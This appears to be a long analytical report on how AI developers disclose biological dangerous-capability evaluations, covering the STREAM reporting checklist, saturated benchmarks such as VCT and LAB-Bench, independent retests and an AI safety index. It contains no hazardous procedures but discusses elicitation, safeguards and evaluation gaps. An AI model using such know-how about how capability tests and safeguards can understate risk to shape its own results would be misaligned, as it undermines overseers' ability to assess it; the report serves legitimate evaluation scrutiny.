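The checklist has 28 criteria, but a test is scored out of 23 at most because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply when people mark written answers and three when a model does. Another three apply to tests with a human baseline and two to tests without one. A test with written answers is therefore scored out of 23 if it has a human baseline and 22 if it doesn't. A multiple-choice test needs no judgement in marking, so it is scored out of 20 with a human baseline and 19 without one.

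### What the three companies left out

For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the three reports earned full credit. For another eight, the best any test earned was half credit, and for the remaining seven, no test earned any. A hypothetical report that combined the best practice from all three companies would score 12 out of 23.

The real reports did worse than that, because no company was best at everything. The table shows the test that each company reported most fully.

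| Report | Best-reported test | Criteria met at least partly | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, written answers | 11 | 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | Parts of LAB-Bench | 11 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT (early version) and WMDP, tied | 5 | 19 |

Reporting also varied within a company. OpenAI met 11 criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for its written questions on biological threats.

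Two of the totals in the table may be swapped. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has written answers and a human baseline, so 23 criteria should apply to it. LAB-Bench is multiple choice, so 20 should apply. The paper instead lists 20 for ProtocolQA and 23 for LAB-Bench. If these are swapped, Anthropic's best test met 55% of the criteria and OpenAI's 48%, instead of the reverse. Either way, both companies disclosed about half of what the checklist requires for their best test, and Google DeepMind about a quarter.

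VCT gives the most direct comparison because all three companies used a version of it. Google DeepMind gave labelled margins of error but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human score without labelled margins of error. Readers need both to tell whether a model has really beaten the experts, and each company could have followed a competitor's example in reporting the part it left out.

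OpenAI explained clearly that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to written answers. For VCT, it noted that it had used a version with one correct answer per question but didn't discuss how this affected the difficulty. OpenAI's o3 tied with the older o1 on that version, but SecureBio later found a gap between them on its own harder version. In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out.

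Reed and colleagues single out three details that all the companies left out. None of them printed an example question from any biology test, even with the sensitive parts removed. This omission matters most for private tests. Anthropic described its 33 knowledge questions as covering biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but readers can't tell from that whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, or whether a good answer was a summary or a detailed procedure, most of which one redacted question would have made clear.

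The reports also lacked full details of elicitation. At a minimum, STREAM requires a report to say how staff prompted the model, how they chose among its answers, and which tools and supporting software it had. Full credit requires more, such as limits on time and computing and, if possible, sample prompts. The companies published some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that one developer took the most common of 32 answers on multiple-choice biology questions and tested a version of its model without safety training, but it found no mention of extra training on the subject of the test. A partial list isn't enough because careless testing can make a low score far less reassuring, as in the invented quiz in the first section.

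Finally, none of the companies stated what results would have changed its verdict, an omission Stein-Perlman had complained about in June. Anthropic came closest with its warning levels, but it didn't say how many of them a model would have to exceed.

The agreement between these critics is weaker evidence than it looks because they did not work independently. Righetti wrote the o1-preview analysis and is an author of both STREAM papers, and McCaslin and colleagues thank Stein-Perlman for comments on the checklist. Some checklist authors also have a professional interest in testing. Two work for SecureBio, which wrote VCT, one of the benchmarks in the comparison, and two work for METR, another evaluator. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments and discloses when it does. The checklist gives developers credit for using outside evaluators, which could create work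 for both organisations. These interests don't make the criteria wrong. Nobody from SecureBio or METR graded the three reports, but all three graders had helped write the standard.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro with the expert scores added

Reed and colleagues used Google DeepMind's chart of six multiple-choice tests to show how much one missing number can matter. The chart compares the new model only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader can tell that it has improved but not whether it is good enough to worry about.

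They redrew the chart with expert scores from three published papers, one each on VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP. On the new chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the experts on three of the six tests and is plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. All three papers had appeared by April 2025, before Google published the biology results, so Google could have added the scores with very little work.

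The companion technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5*, describes the knowledge in the questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. The tests can therefore rule out that risk only if a model clearly fails them. With expert performance as the pass mark, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't clearly fail any of the six, so the multiple-choice half of the testing ruled nothing out.

Like the model card, the technical report has no human scores for these tests. It does report, in Google's favour, that many of the ideas in the new model's answers were already available by prompting Gemini 2.0. This suggests that the specialists saw a smaller improvement than the rising scores imply, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.0 was harmless.

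The redrawn chart is also flawed because it compares scores from two versions of VCT, as Reed and colleagues note in the caption. The experts scored 22.1% on the hard multiple-response format, while Gemini took an early version with one correct answer per question. If each question in that version had four options, random guessing would score about 25%, higher than the experts. The paper doesn't name the three tests on which Gemini came out ahead, but VCT is almost certainly one of them, because the experts' score is so low. A fair count is therefore two clear wins for Gemini, three rough draws, and the VCT comparison, which shows almost nothing.

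The draws are uncertain too. Google DeepMind ran each test 100 times, which averages out the luck of a single run but can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions in a test as short as Cloning Scenarios.

A separate study, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025), makes the overall picture more likely to be right. It ran 27 models on eight benchmarks, ten times each. Several matched or beat experts on Cloning Scenarios and the biology part of WMDP. On the text-only questions from VCT, o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Justen also co-authored VCT, and o3's result can't substitute for Gemini's, but the study shows that a strong model from the same spring could beat the virologists by a wide margin.

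Scoring the report with STREAM would have revealed the mismatch as well as the missing scores, because a developer gets full credit for a baseline only if it explains how the human test differed from the model's. Google DeepMind could have explained the difference in one more sentence.

### Dangerous details and leaked questions

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this. An attacker might learn something useful from a detailed account of a biology test, or learn that a model is worth trying. Published test questions can also leak into the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory.

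The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) in March, a month before the o3 report. It sorts information into what developers should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. It recommends publishing one example question from a benchmark, with hazardous details removed, and the scores of any people who took part in a test. The Forum describes these as general guidelines and allows exceptions when a result is itself dangerous. Still, the recommendations make it hard for the three companies to argue that a redacted question or an expert score is too dangerous to publish.

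McCaslin and colleagues suggest the same remedy. They include a mock question with the pathogen, the method and most of the answer blacked out. The reader can still see how long and detailed a good answer has to be, and a note explains that the question is of about average difficulty. OpenAI had published similar redacted examples in 2024. On the risk of leaks, Reed and colleagues point out that a single question reveals far less than the whole set.

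The dispute over elicitation is harder to settle. A list of the prompts and tools that got the best biology results from a model could help an attacker do the same, and it may have commercial value. The Forum put these details in the group meant for trusted experts, but acknowledged in a footnote that many experts wanted them public and that it had found no consensus. As a compromise, it suggested that companies could publish how many hours they spent or the general kind of method they used, such as giving the model tools.

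STREAM handles sensitive details through third-party attestation. The developer leaves them out of the report and gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which checks them and provides a statement for the developer to print. A grader then treats the withheld details as if the developer had disclosed them. Reed and colleagues followed this rule, and no report earned any credit on the elicitation criterion, so none can have included an adequate statement of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic had both given outsiders some access, but that helps the public only if the outsiders state what they checked and what they thought of it.

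The closest thing in practice to attestation in STREAM's sense is the reporting that SecureBio now does alongside some releases. Under its published principles, a developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio has to state whether any redaction affects its conclusions. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio disclosed that it had the model for a week in April 2026, with the biological content filters off. To detect leaks, it keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. This reporting is valuable, but it provides assurance only about SecureBio's own tests. Attestation would require someone to examine the prompts, tools and settings behind the developer's scores.

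The Forum's paper also reports that some experts think a company should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is then less to hide and outsiders need to be able to check the claim. A company that finds a dangerous ability has a better case for secrecy. In the spring verdicts, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, for Sonnet 4, Anthropic all claimed that a dangerous ability was missing, so by this argument they should have published more than usual.

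### Holistic judgement

The companies have a different reason for not stating what would have changed a verdict. OpenAI relies on holistic judgement, and a fixed rule could force a bad decision if a test proved faulty or the most worrying evidence was something no one had thought to measure.

Reed and colleagues accept most of this. They agree that the science is too young for binding rules and don't ask for them. They want developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk than expected, and to revise it as they learn more. OpenAI already sets such levels for its own use, so it would mostly just need to disclose them.

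In a mock example from McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary company tells the British and American institutes before testing begins that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is an uplift for novices of at least 30 percentage points. In Anthropic's planning trial, the group with Opus 4 scored 38 points above the control group and the group with Sonnet 4 scored 17 points above it, so only Opus 4 would have met the uplift condition. The 30-point figure is only an illustration, but if Anthropic had published a rule of this form, its readers would have known why it treated the two models differently.

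A company can still change a published level that doesn't bind it, as Anthropic did with its virology trial in February 2026. Outsiders could see and question that change because Anthropic had published both numbers, whereas OpenAI could have changed its internal levels for o3 without anyone outside knowing. A company can also choose a generous level at the start, but if it publishes the level, critics can object, as they did with the fivefold uplift that no group could reach.

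### What the checklist doesn't cover

The first version of STREAM applies only to benchmarks, so Reed and colleagues left out human uplift trials and expert red-teaming, which had counted for more than benchmarks in the spring verdicts. A company could therefore raise its score substantially without explaining the evidence that had decided the verdict, although the criteria on interpretation would still require it to identify that evidence.

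McCaslin and colleagues give some preliminary advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. They recommend that organisers explain how they chose the task and whether they consulted specialists. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues have since proposed a fuller framework in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). They start from four kinds of validity that social scientists use to judge experiments, and add a fifth principle covering transparency and whether others can repeat and verify the work.

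The grades are also from one season. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed, and some later reports support this. In November 2025 Google published a separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that explains how the company identifies the scenarios it worries about, the subject of STREAM's first criterion. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 gave enough detail about one test's time and token limits for outside reviewers to argue that the limits were too tight. These are only two examples, and showing whether the weak areas of 2025 have improved would take a new round of grading on the same criteria.

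*Evaluation Cards* (2026) takes a looser approach. It describes a system that links reports to records of test runs and to information about each benchmark, and uses it to monitor public reporting across the field. Its designers call it a permissive standard, in contrast to a prescriptive checklist. The system can cover far more models than three people scoring reports in a spreadsheet, but because it requires less of developers, it is also less likely to expose a missing elicitation detail. Government testers recommend much the same reporting as STREAM. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site from an international network of testing bodies, recommends giving enough information for results to be "understood, trusted, and used responsibly".

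The biggest gap in STREAM is that it covers safeguards only as a test condition, recording whether they were on or off. A report could get full marks without addressing whether the filters work. The gap opened while McCaslin and colleagues were finishing the checklist, and by August 2025 all three companies were defending their strongest models by pointing to safeguards. A GovAI proposal, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, tries to fill this gap. It recommends that companies measure their filters on shared benchmarks and publish how easily users can get around them and how often they block harmless requests. It also recommends a separate account for each way of offering a model, since protections can differ between platforms. A single statement per model would hide cases like Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the biological filters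 were missing for about a year.

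## Surveys across developers and the problem of saturated tests

A report could meet every STREAM criterion and still reveal little about a model's risk if its tests could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Ho and Berg examined this problem in June 2025, two months before STREAM came out. They read model reports from eight developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek), sorted the biology tests by type, and asked how much the results revealed about whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon.

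### What the eight developers reported

Ho and Berg defined a benchmark narrowly as a set of closed questions that software can mark. The table shows how many of each company's biology tests met that definition.

| Developer | Model report | Biology tests | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 80% |

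The percentages come from very few tests. OpenAI had four, so reclassifying one changes its share by 25 points. One of the two that were not counted as benchmarks used written answers that a model marked, and counting it as a benchmark would raise the share to 75%. Ho and Berg treated the four parts of LAB-Bench as a single test. Counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to seven out of 13, or 54%. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore means little. Google DeepMind's figure depends less on these choices because only one of its tests was not a benchmark.

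The companies differed more in how much they disclosed. Ho and Berg found clear warning levels for individual tests only in Anthropic's report. Meta wrote that it had tested its Llama 4 models for chemical, biological and similar dangers, but the only detail it gave was that this included red-teaming.

The other four companies had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. xAI came closest, writing in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biology tests, but it did not say whether it had used them. Even one or two lines on a test's method and results would have been enough for credit. Readers could not tell whether a company had run tests and kept them private.

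Ho and Berg also pointed out that developers have a reason to test or report too little, because a worrying result means extra safeguards. They suggested giving more weight to tests by outsiders such as government institutes. But outsiders tested less often, and some withheld the names of the models.

### Scores above the experts

Ho and Berg charted models' scores over time on 11 public benchmarks. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they scored clearly above them on most of the benchmarks and close to full marks on several. Of the three benchmarks that companies used most, LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated. VCT wasn't, because the best model still got more than half the questions wrong.

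Their summary slightly overstated this evidence by describing the public benchmarks as "essentially entirely saturated", although they had just made an exception for VCT. Their chart also includes FigQA, the part of LAB-Bench about reading scientific figures, on which Claude Opus 4 scored well below the human score. The overall pattern holds despite these two exceptions.

Scores this high no longer support the claim that a model is too weak to help an amateur, but they don't show that it can help either. A model could score highly because it is good at coaching people, or because it was trained on many textbooks and is good at eliminating wrong answers. A company needs other evidence to call its model safe or dangerous.

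Ho and Berg considered taking the scores at face value, which would mean that some amateurs were only now becoming able to make a weapon with AI's help. They thought the VCT results particularly supported this idea, but hesitated to infer real help from multiple-choice answers because benchmarks almost always leave out the complications of real work.

The remaining tests could in principle have settled the question, but the companies disclosed too little about them. Ho and Berg cited Anthropic's planning trial, which had an undisclosed rubric and a fivefold warning level that seemed impossible to reach. They concluded that outsiders could do little more than trust the companies, even those that had published the most.

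### What Ho and Berg concluded

They believed that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they also believed that Anthropic was largely justified in putting ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4.

Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous, but Anthropic's policy required the company to show that they weren't, and saturated tests couldn't do that. Sceptics had objected that the tests ignored physical bottlenecks. Ho and Berg thought this was a fair point but that it didn't rule out the danger.

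The survey mostly covers language models, and Ho and Berg noted that specialised tools for designing proteins and other molecules might matter more for the worst outcomes. It also isn't fully independent of the other criticism, because they thanked Righetti and Greenblatt for comments. Their counts and chart of scores don't depend on opinion, though, and readers can check them against the companies' reports.

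### LAB-Bench in two Anthropic reports

Saturated tests tend to stay in use. Ho and Berg suggested that this is because running an existing test is easier than inventing one, and because a fixed test allows comparisons between models. Two Anthropic reports, published about three months apart, show how the continued use of saturated tests can confuse a reader.

In February 2025 Anthropic reported testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four parts of LAB-Bench, with a warning level of human performance or better on all four. The model did slightly better than its predecessor on each. Anthropic wrote that it considered the benchmark saturated for the purpose of setting safeguards and no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation".

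In May, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same four parts of LAB-Bench, using the same warning level. Opus 4 matched or beat the human score on every part except FigQA, and Sonnet 4 was "nearing the human baseline". As Stein-Perlman had noted, the LAB-Bench section does not refer back to the February statement.

The February statement is a little puzzling. According to the May report, Sonnet 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three of the parts but was still only approaching the human score, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet had probably not reached the warning level when Anthropic declared the test saturated. Perhaps the company meant that scores were too close to that level for a shortfall to be reassuring. If so, this was even more true in May.

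The May report still sets a warning level for LAB-Bench, although Anthropic could reply that it was using the test only to track progress, which both reports give as a use for it. The same report calls VCT saturated and describes a software test as "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation", so Anthropic was still applying such labels. It applied VCT's label late, since its models had already passed the human score on that test in February.

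The omission probably didn't change the verdict on Sonnet 4. Anthropic's summary of its reasons mentions the long virology tasks, the red-teaming and the planning trial, but not LAB-Bench. But the omission could mislead a reader who has only the May report into taking "nearing the human baseline" as mild reassurance.

The two reports also show why a developer would want to keep an old benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a long virology task in February, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on two such tasks in May. Anthropic had changed the tests in between, and on the new ones Sonnet 4 was slightly better. In the planning trial, Anthropic first put the older model's uplift at about 2.1, but the figure became 1.53 after Deloitte revised its marking rubric, so Sonnet 4's 1.70 was a rise. A fixed public benchmark keeps scores comparable, and keeping one is reasonable if each report repeats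 what the company no longer believes the benchmark can show.

### Scores since the survey

VCT results have followed the course Ho and Berg expected. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported that o3 scored 43.8% when the test came out in spring 2025, higher than 94% of the expert virologists. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%. That was the highest score SecureBio had recorded, and it beat every human expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before.

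VCT can still rank models, since GPT-5.5 got almost half the questions wrong, but the strongest models already score at least as high as every expert who took the test.

Newer and harder tests haven't changed this. SecureBio has written three more question sets in the same spirit.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% |
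| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on a few especially worrying viruses | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | 96 written-answer questions on very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on all three tests, except one who answered only two of the World Class Bio questions. The comparison is rough because experts often took only part of a test. Still, SecureBio meant World Class Bio to cover knowledge that only a handful of people have, and earlier OpenAI models had also beaten all the experts on it.

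Refusals now also make it hard to say which model knows most. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio found that both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but those may have been the easier ones.

SecureBio has since put all its scores on a public dashboard, covering models from nine companies over more than three years under identical settings. This partly addresses Ho and Berg's complaint that readers rarely learn how one company's model does on another's tests, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's private tests remain unavailable. SecureBio also expects the dashboard to show when a test saturates. It is less clear what to do once a test has saturated. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, by a departing member of the organisation, lists measuring models that exceed all human experts first among pressing,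 neglected problems.

Models had nearly saturated parts of the original LAB-Bench, so Laurent and colleagues made the tasks more realistic in LABBench2, published in May 2026. It has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which no longer offer a list of answers. Models often have to find the right paper or database entry before they can start. Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the matching parts of the old benchmark, depending on the model and the task.

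The new troubleshooting questions address one of Ho and Berg's objections to ProtocolQA, that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. Some use unpublished procedures that the question writers supplied. However, the errors are still deliberately inserted, and these 125 questions are only about 7% of the benchmark. Much of the rest tests whether a model can find and read scientific literature.

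LABBench2 leaves developers room to measure progress, but it doesn't yet help much in judging whether a model is safe. Its results compare models' scores with one another and with scores on the old benchmark, but not with human experts' scores, so nobody can say what score would be low enough to be reassuring. The strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, date from late 2025, and newer models would probably score higher.

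Anthropic no longer needs a low score on the novice question. It treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as able to help with known weapons and released it with the same biological protections as its Opus counterpart, Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 4 did not have the same protections as its Opus counterpart.

### The AI Safety Index

The widest survey of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers much more than biology. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, is best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Its first index, in December 2024, graded six companies. The fourth, in July 2026, grades nine on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment.

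The institute's staff collect the evidence, mostly from public documents, and send the companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered this time. A panel of seven outside reviewers then gives each company a letter grade in each area. For 2026 the panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a youth advocacy group. According to the biographies in the report, none of the seven has a background in biosecurity. Reviewers grade only areas they know, decide how much each indicator counts, and keep their individual grades confidential. The institute averages the grades.

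Biology has no grade of its own. The risk-assessment grade covers six indicators, and biological and chemical risk is one of five rows in the indicator on dangerous abilities. If a reviewer weighted the indicators and rows equally, that row would count for about 3% of the grade. Biology also comes up in the indicators on elicitation and human uplift trials, so its actual share is somewhat larger, but outsiders can't work out how much.

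The rows are more informative than the grades. Set beside Ho and Berg's survey, they show what changed in a year.

| Developer | June 2025, from Ho and Berg | June 2026, from the Future of Life Institute | Risk-assessment grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten biology tests | Tests, methods and verdict for Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Four tests | Tests, methods and verdict for GPT-5.5 | C+ |
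| Google DeepMind | Five tests | Tests, methods and verdict for Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ |
| Meta | Tests mentioned without detail | Tests, methods and verdict for Muse Spark | D+ |
| xAI | Nothing | Some tests of Grok 4.1, but no risk level | D- |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | Nothing | Nothing | F |
| Z.ai | Not covered | No details | F |

Meta changed the most. It concluded that Muse Spark met its "high risk" level for chemical and biological danger before safeguards were applied, and published its reasons. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral remained silent.

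The grades reflect this divide between companies that test and publish and companies that don't, and showing that divide is probably their safest use. An F for Mistral doesn't mean its models are dangerous. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume the companies' official reports are true.

Small differences between grades mean much less. OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in the text of the 2026 report but a C in the tables. Its score is 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Every other company's letter matches its score rounded down, so the C is presumably correct. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, but the panel has since gained a member and the index has gained two indicators, and either change could account for such a small shortfall. The institute says OpenAI now leads in risk assessment,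 but the top three companies all have the same letter in that category.

One of the panel's main criticisms, that no company had run a human uplift trial on its selected flagship model, also depends on which models the institute chose. Anthropic had not run one on Claude Opus 4.7, but it had run its virology trial on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview earlier the same year. The grading sheet mentions the Opus 4.6 trial, so reviewers could take it into account, but the summary does not mention it.

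An advocacy group organised the grades, so some readers will discount them. The concern has some basis, since one indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. But that indicator belongs to the area on information sharing and doesn't affect the risk-assessment grade. The institute also publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers who distrust the grades can assess that evidence themselves.

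The panel didn't judge whether each company's conclusion about biological risk was right. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every human expert on VCT, one of the tests listed on its sheet. Google DeepMind nevertheless concluded that the model was below the company's novice threshold, because its answers at critical stages were not complete and detailed enough. That may be correct, since VCT covers only part of the work. To check it, the panel would have needed the answers and the experts' assessments of them, but it had only public documents and the companies' replies to the questionnaire.

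## Repeat tests by outsiders and the effect of prompting, tools and model version

A reader who doubts a published score can sometimes run the test again. SecureBio and a US government institute have tested models that OpenAI also reported on, and OpenAI has retested some of its own models under new conditions. A second score can differ from the first because of the answer format, the tools, the person using the model or the version of the model. Whether the first score was misleading depends on which of these changed.

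### One correct answer or several

In December 2024 OpenAI tested o1 on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, an early multiple-choice version of VCT with one correct answer per question. The model scored 59%, 18 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. The newer o3 also scored 59% in April 2025.

SecureBio later tested both models in its harder multiple-response format, where o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues, who compared the two pairs of scores, suggest that the easier format may have become saturated.

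A model can often earn the mark with partial knowledge in the one-answer format. In the harder format it loses the mark if it misjudges one statement, so small improvements in judging statements produce larger gains in score. Suppose every question has five statements and a model judges each one independently. A score of 35% would mean that it judges about 81% of statements correctly (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35), and a score of 44% would mean about 85%, so a gain of about four points in accuracy per statement would raise the score by nine points.

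The one-answer format should still have shown some of this gain. On the same assumptions, a model that picked at random among the statements it believed would have risen from about 57% to about 65%. Since o3 gained nothing, something else probably held its score down. Faulty or ambiguous questions could have limited the score. Chance could also have played a part, because each score on 350 questions has a margin of error of about five points. SecureBio also changed the question set slightly before publishing its final version, so the format wasn't the only difference.

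o3 scored lower in the retest but did better relative to virologists, who averaged 40% in the one-answer format and 22.1% in the harder one. It went from scoring about one and a half times their average to scoring twice their average. The retest also corrected the impression that o3 was no better than o1.

OpenAI has since adopted SecureBio's format, and the two organisations' scores now agree closely. In July 2026 OpenAI reported 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 54%. In September OpenAI reported 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra, which preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, and SecureBio got 57.8%.

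### BioLP-bench and its baseline

BioLP-bench, a public test by Igor Ivanov, resembles the written version of ProtocolQA. A model has to find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure and answer in its own words. GPT-4o scored 17% and o1-preview 36%, against an estimated 38% for human experts.

OpenAI had left BioLP-bench out of its September 2024 report on o1-preview but included it in the December report on o1. OpenAI's result for o1-preview was also 36%, and two versions of o1 scored 33–34%. The company described the models as slightly below the average expert.

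On BioLP-bench, o1-preview reached more than nine-tenths of the expert score. On the written ProtocolQA, a test of much the same kind, models of similar strength reached only about half the median score of OpenAI's PhD scientists.

Ivanov doubted that the two groups of experts were comparable. He had recruited graduate students because he couldn't afford anyone more senior, while FutureHouse had used PhD-level scientists for the original ProtocolQA. If PhD scientists would do better than 38% on BioLP-bench, o1-preview was further behind them than it seemed.

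Ivanov was more worried by how the two tests compared models. An older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 48% and 53% on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, but 7.1% and 17% on BioLP-bench. He concluded that the tests might not measure what people think they measure.

Righetti was less troubled, because human experts and o1-preview had both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, as one would expect if BioLP-bench were simply harder. His explanation works for o1-preview, but it doesn't explain why Claude scored about a seventh as high on BioLP-bench as on ProtocolQA, and GPT-4o about a third as high. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice version don't explain this either, because Claude and GPT-4o remain close on ProtocolQA and far apart on BioLP-bench after 20 points are taken off both ProtocolQA scores.

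On BioLP-bench, o1-preview appeared more capable than OpenAI had suggested in its September report, but a single baseline from graduate students is weak evidence that the model had reached expert level.

### DNA software and other tools

Righetti had suggested that o1-preview might do better on Cloning Scenarios with the DNA software that human experts use. The US AI Safety Institute tried this in a pilot study, published about a month after OpenAI's report, that gave o1-preview and several other models tools including DNA software. The tools improved performance on another biology task but had "no clear effect" on Cloning Scenarios, where some models did slightly worse.

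This did not overturn OpenAI's reported result, and it counts against the assumption that a model tested without tools must have scored too low. But it was a pilot with one set-up, and OpenAI did not yet let users connect its o1 models to outside tools. A model with a better connection or more practice might have scored higher.

OpenAI's December report shows how much test results can depend on the software a model works through. OpenAI asked models to do routine computer work for a laboratory, such as finding a record in a public database or placing an order with a supplier. Some runs used OpenAI's own software, and others used a browser tool from the testing company Ranger. o1-preview found the database record every time with OpenAI's software and never with Ranger's tool. The smaller o1-mini placed the order every time with Ranger's tool and never with OpenAI's software.

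A report that gave only one set of these results would have shown a model failing at something it could do. OpenAI published both sets and concluded that models could not yet automate such work, which was fair because no set-up got above 10% on a third task. The numbers are rough, though. OpenAI describes them as success rates over ten attempts, but two of them are 17% and 83%, which are impossible with ten attempts but would fit six.

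Tools now seem to make little difference to scores on question-and-answer tests. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent. The best scores from any configuration were 53.5% on VCT, 60.0% on the molecular biology test and 68.3% on World Class Bio, and the model scored about the same without Codex. These tests mostly measure what a model already knows, so the result may not apply to tasks that require running software or searching databases.

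### Novices working with GPT-4o

OpenAI's written questions on biological threats allow a different comparison, between a model on its own and a person using it. For its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, OpenAI had experts and novices answer such questions. As Righetti had noted, novices scored 20–30% with only the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o as well. Novices with the model did better than experts with only the internet, who scored 30–50%.

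A month later, in the o1-preview report, GPT-4o scored close to zero on questions that appear to be the same. If the two results are comparable, a model's score when working alone is a very weak indicator of how much it can help someone.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's questions for GPT-4o and o1 were the same, or at least overlapped. OpenAI describes them in nearly identical words in both reports and says each time that it wrote them with Gryphon Scientific. For the o1 report, biologists also compared models' answers with human experts' answers, which OpenAI took from its GPT-4o tests. It could hardly have reused those answers if the questions had been entirely new.

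For the o1 report, OpenAI used a model to grade the answers and adjusted the rubric after a biosecurity expert checked the results, so scores from August and September may not be on the same scale.

Refusals or strict marking probably explain GPT-4o's near-zero score better than a lack of knowledge does. In the comparisons with human answers, OpenAI found that a version of the model without safety training was "competitive with" the experts.

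The novices' gain comes from comparing people with and without the model, so it is still substantial whatever the model scores on its own. It makes GPT-4o look more useful to a beginner than the solo score does. The gap between near zero and 50–70% is too uncertain to show how much a person adds to a model.

### Which version OpenAI tested

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 with a report in which the model often did no better than o1-preview, and sometimes worse. o1 solved 13% of college-level hacking challenges, against 25% for o1-preview. Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, found the results unbelievable until he learned that OpenAI had run the tests on an earlier version of o1.

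An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon publicly confirmed that the company had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, that followed instructions less well. He also said the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". His explanation was that the company was progressing so fast that it had to write more of these reports, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

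Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had attached the results for a weaker model to a stronger one. He argued that a company needs an upper bound on what its model can do to make a safety decision, but OpenAI described its results as a lower bound. He sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released model, but had no substantive reply two days later.

One of his complaints was a little unfair. He suggested that OpenAI hadn't found time to mention in its report that the results were out of date, but OpenAI did write there that it had tested a "near-final" model and that the released model's scores might vary. The wording still gave readers little warning, because "near-final" suggests a small difference and Roon described a noticeable one.

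The biology scores for o1 are therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount. The best available guide to the size of the gap is o1-preview, whose final version scored between six and eight points higher on ProtocolQA than the versions OpenAI had charted. A gain of that size on BioLP-bench would have moved o1 from just below the expert baseline to just above it. Mowshowitz assumed that OpenAI's "medium" rating for biological risk was still right for the final model, and said he would be surprised if any of its ratings should have been "high".

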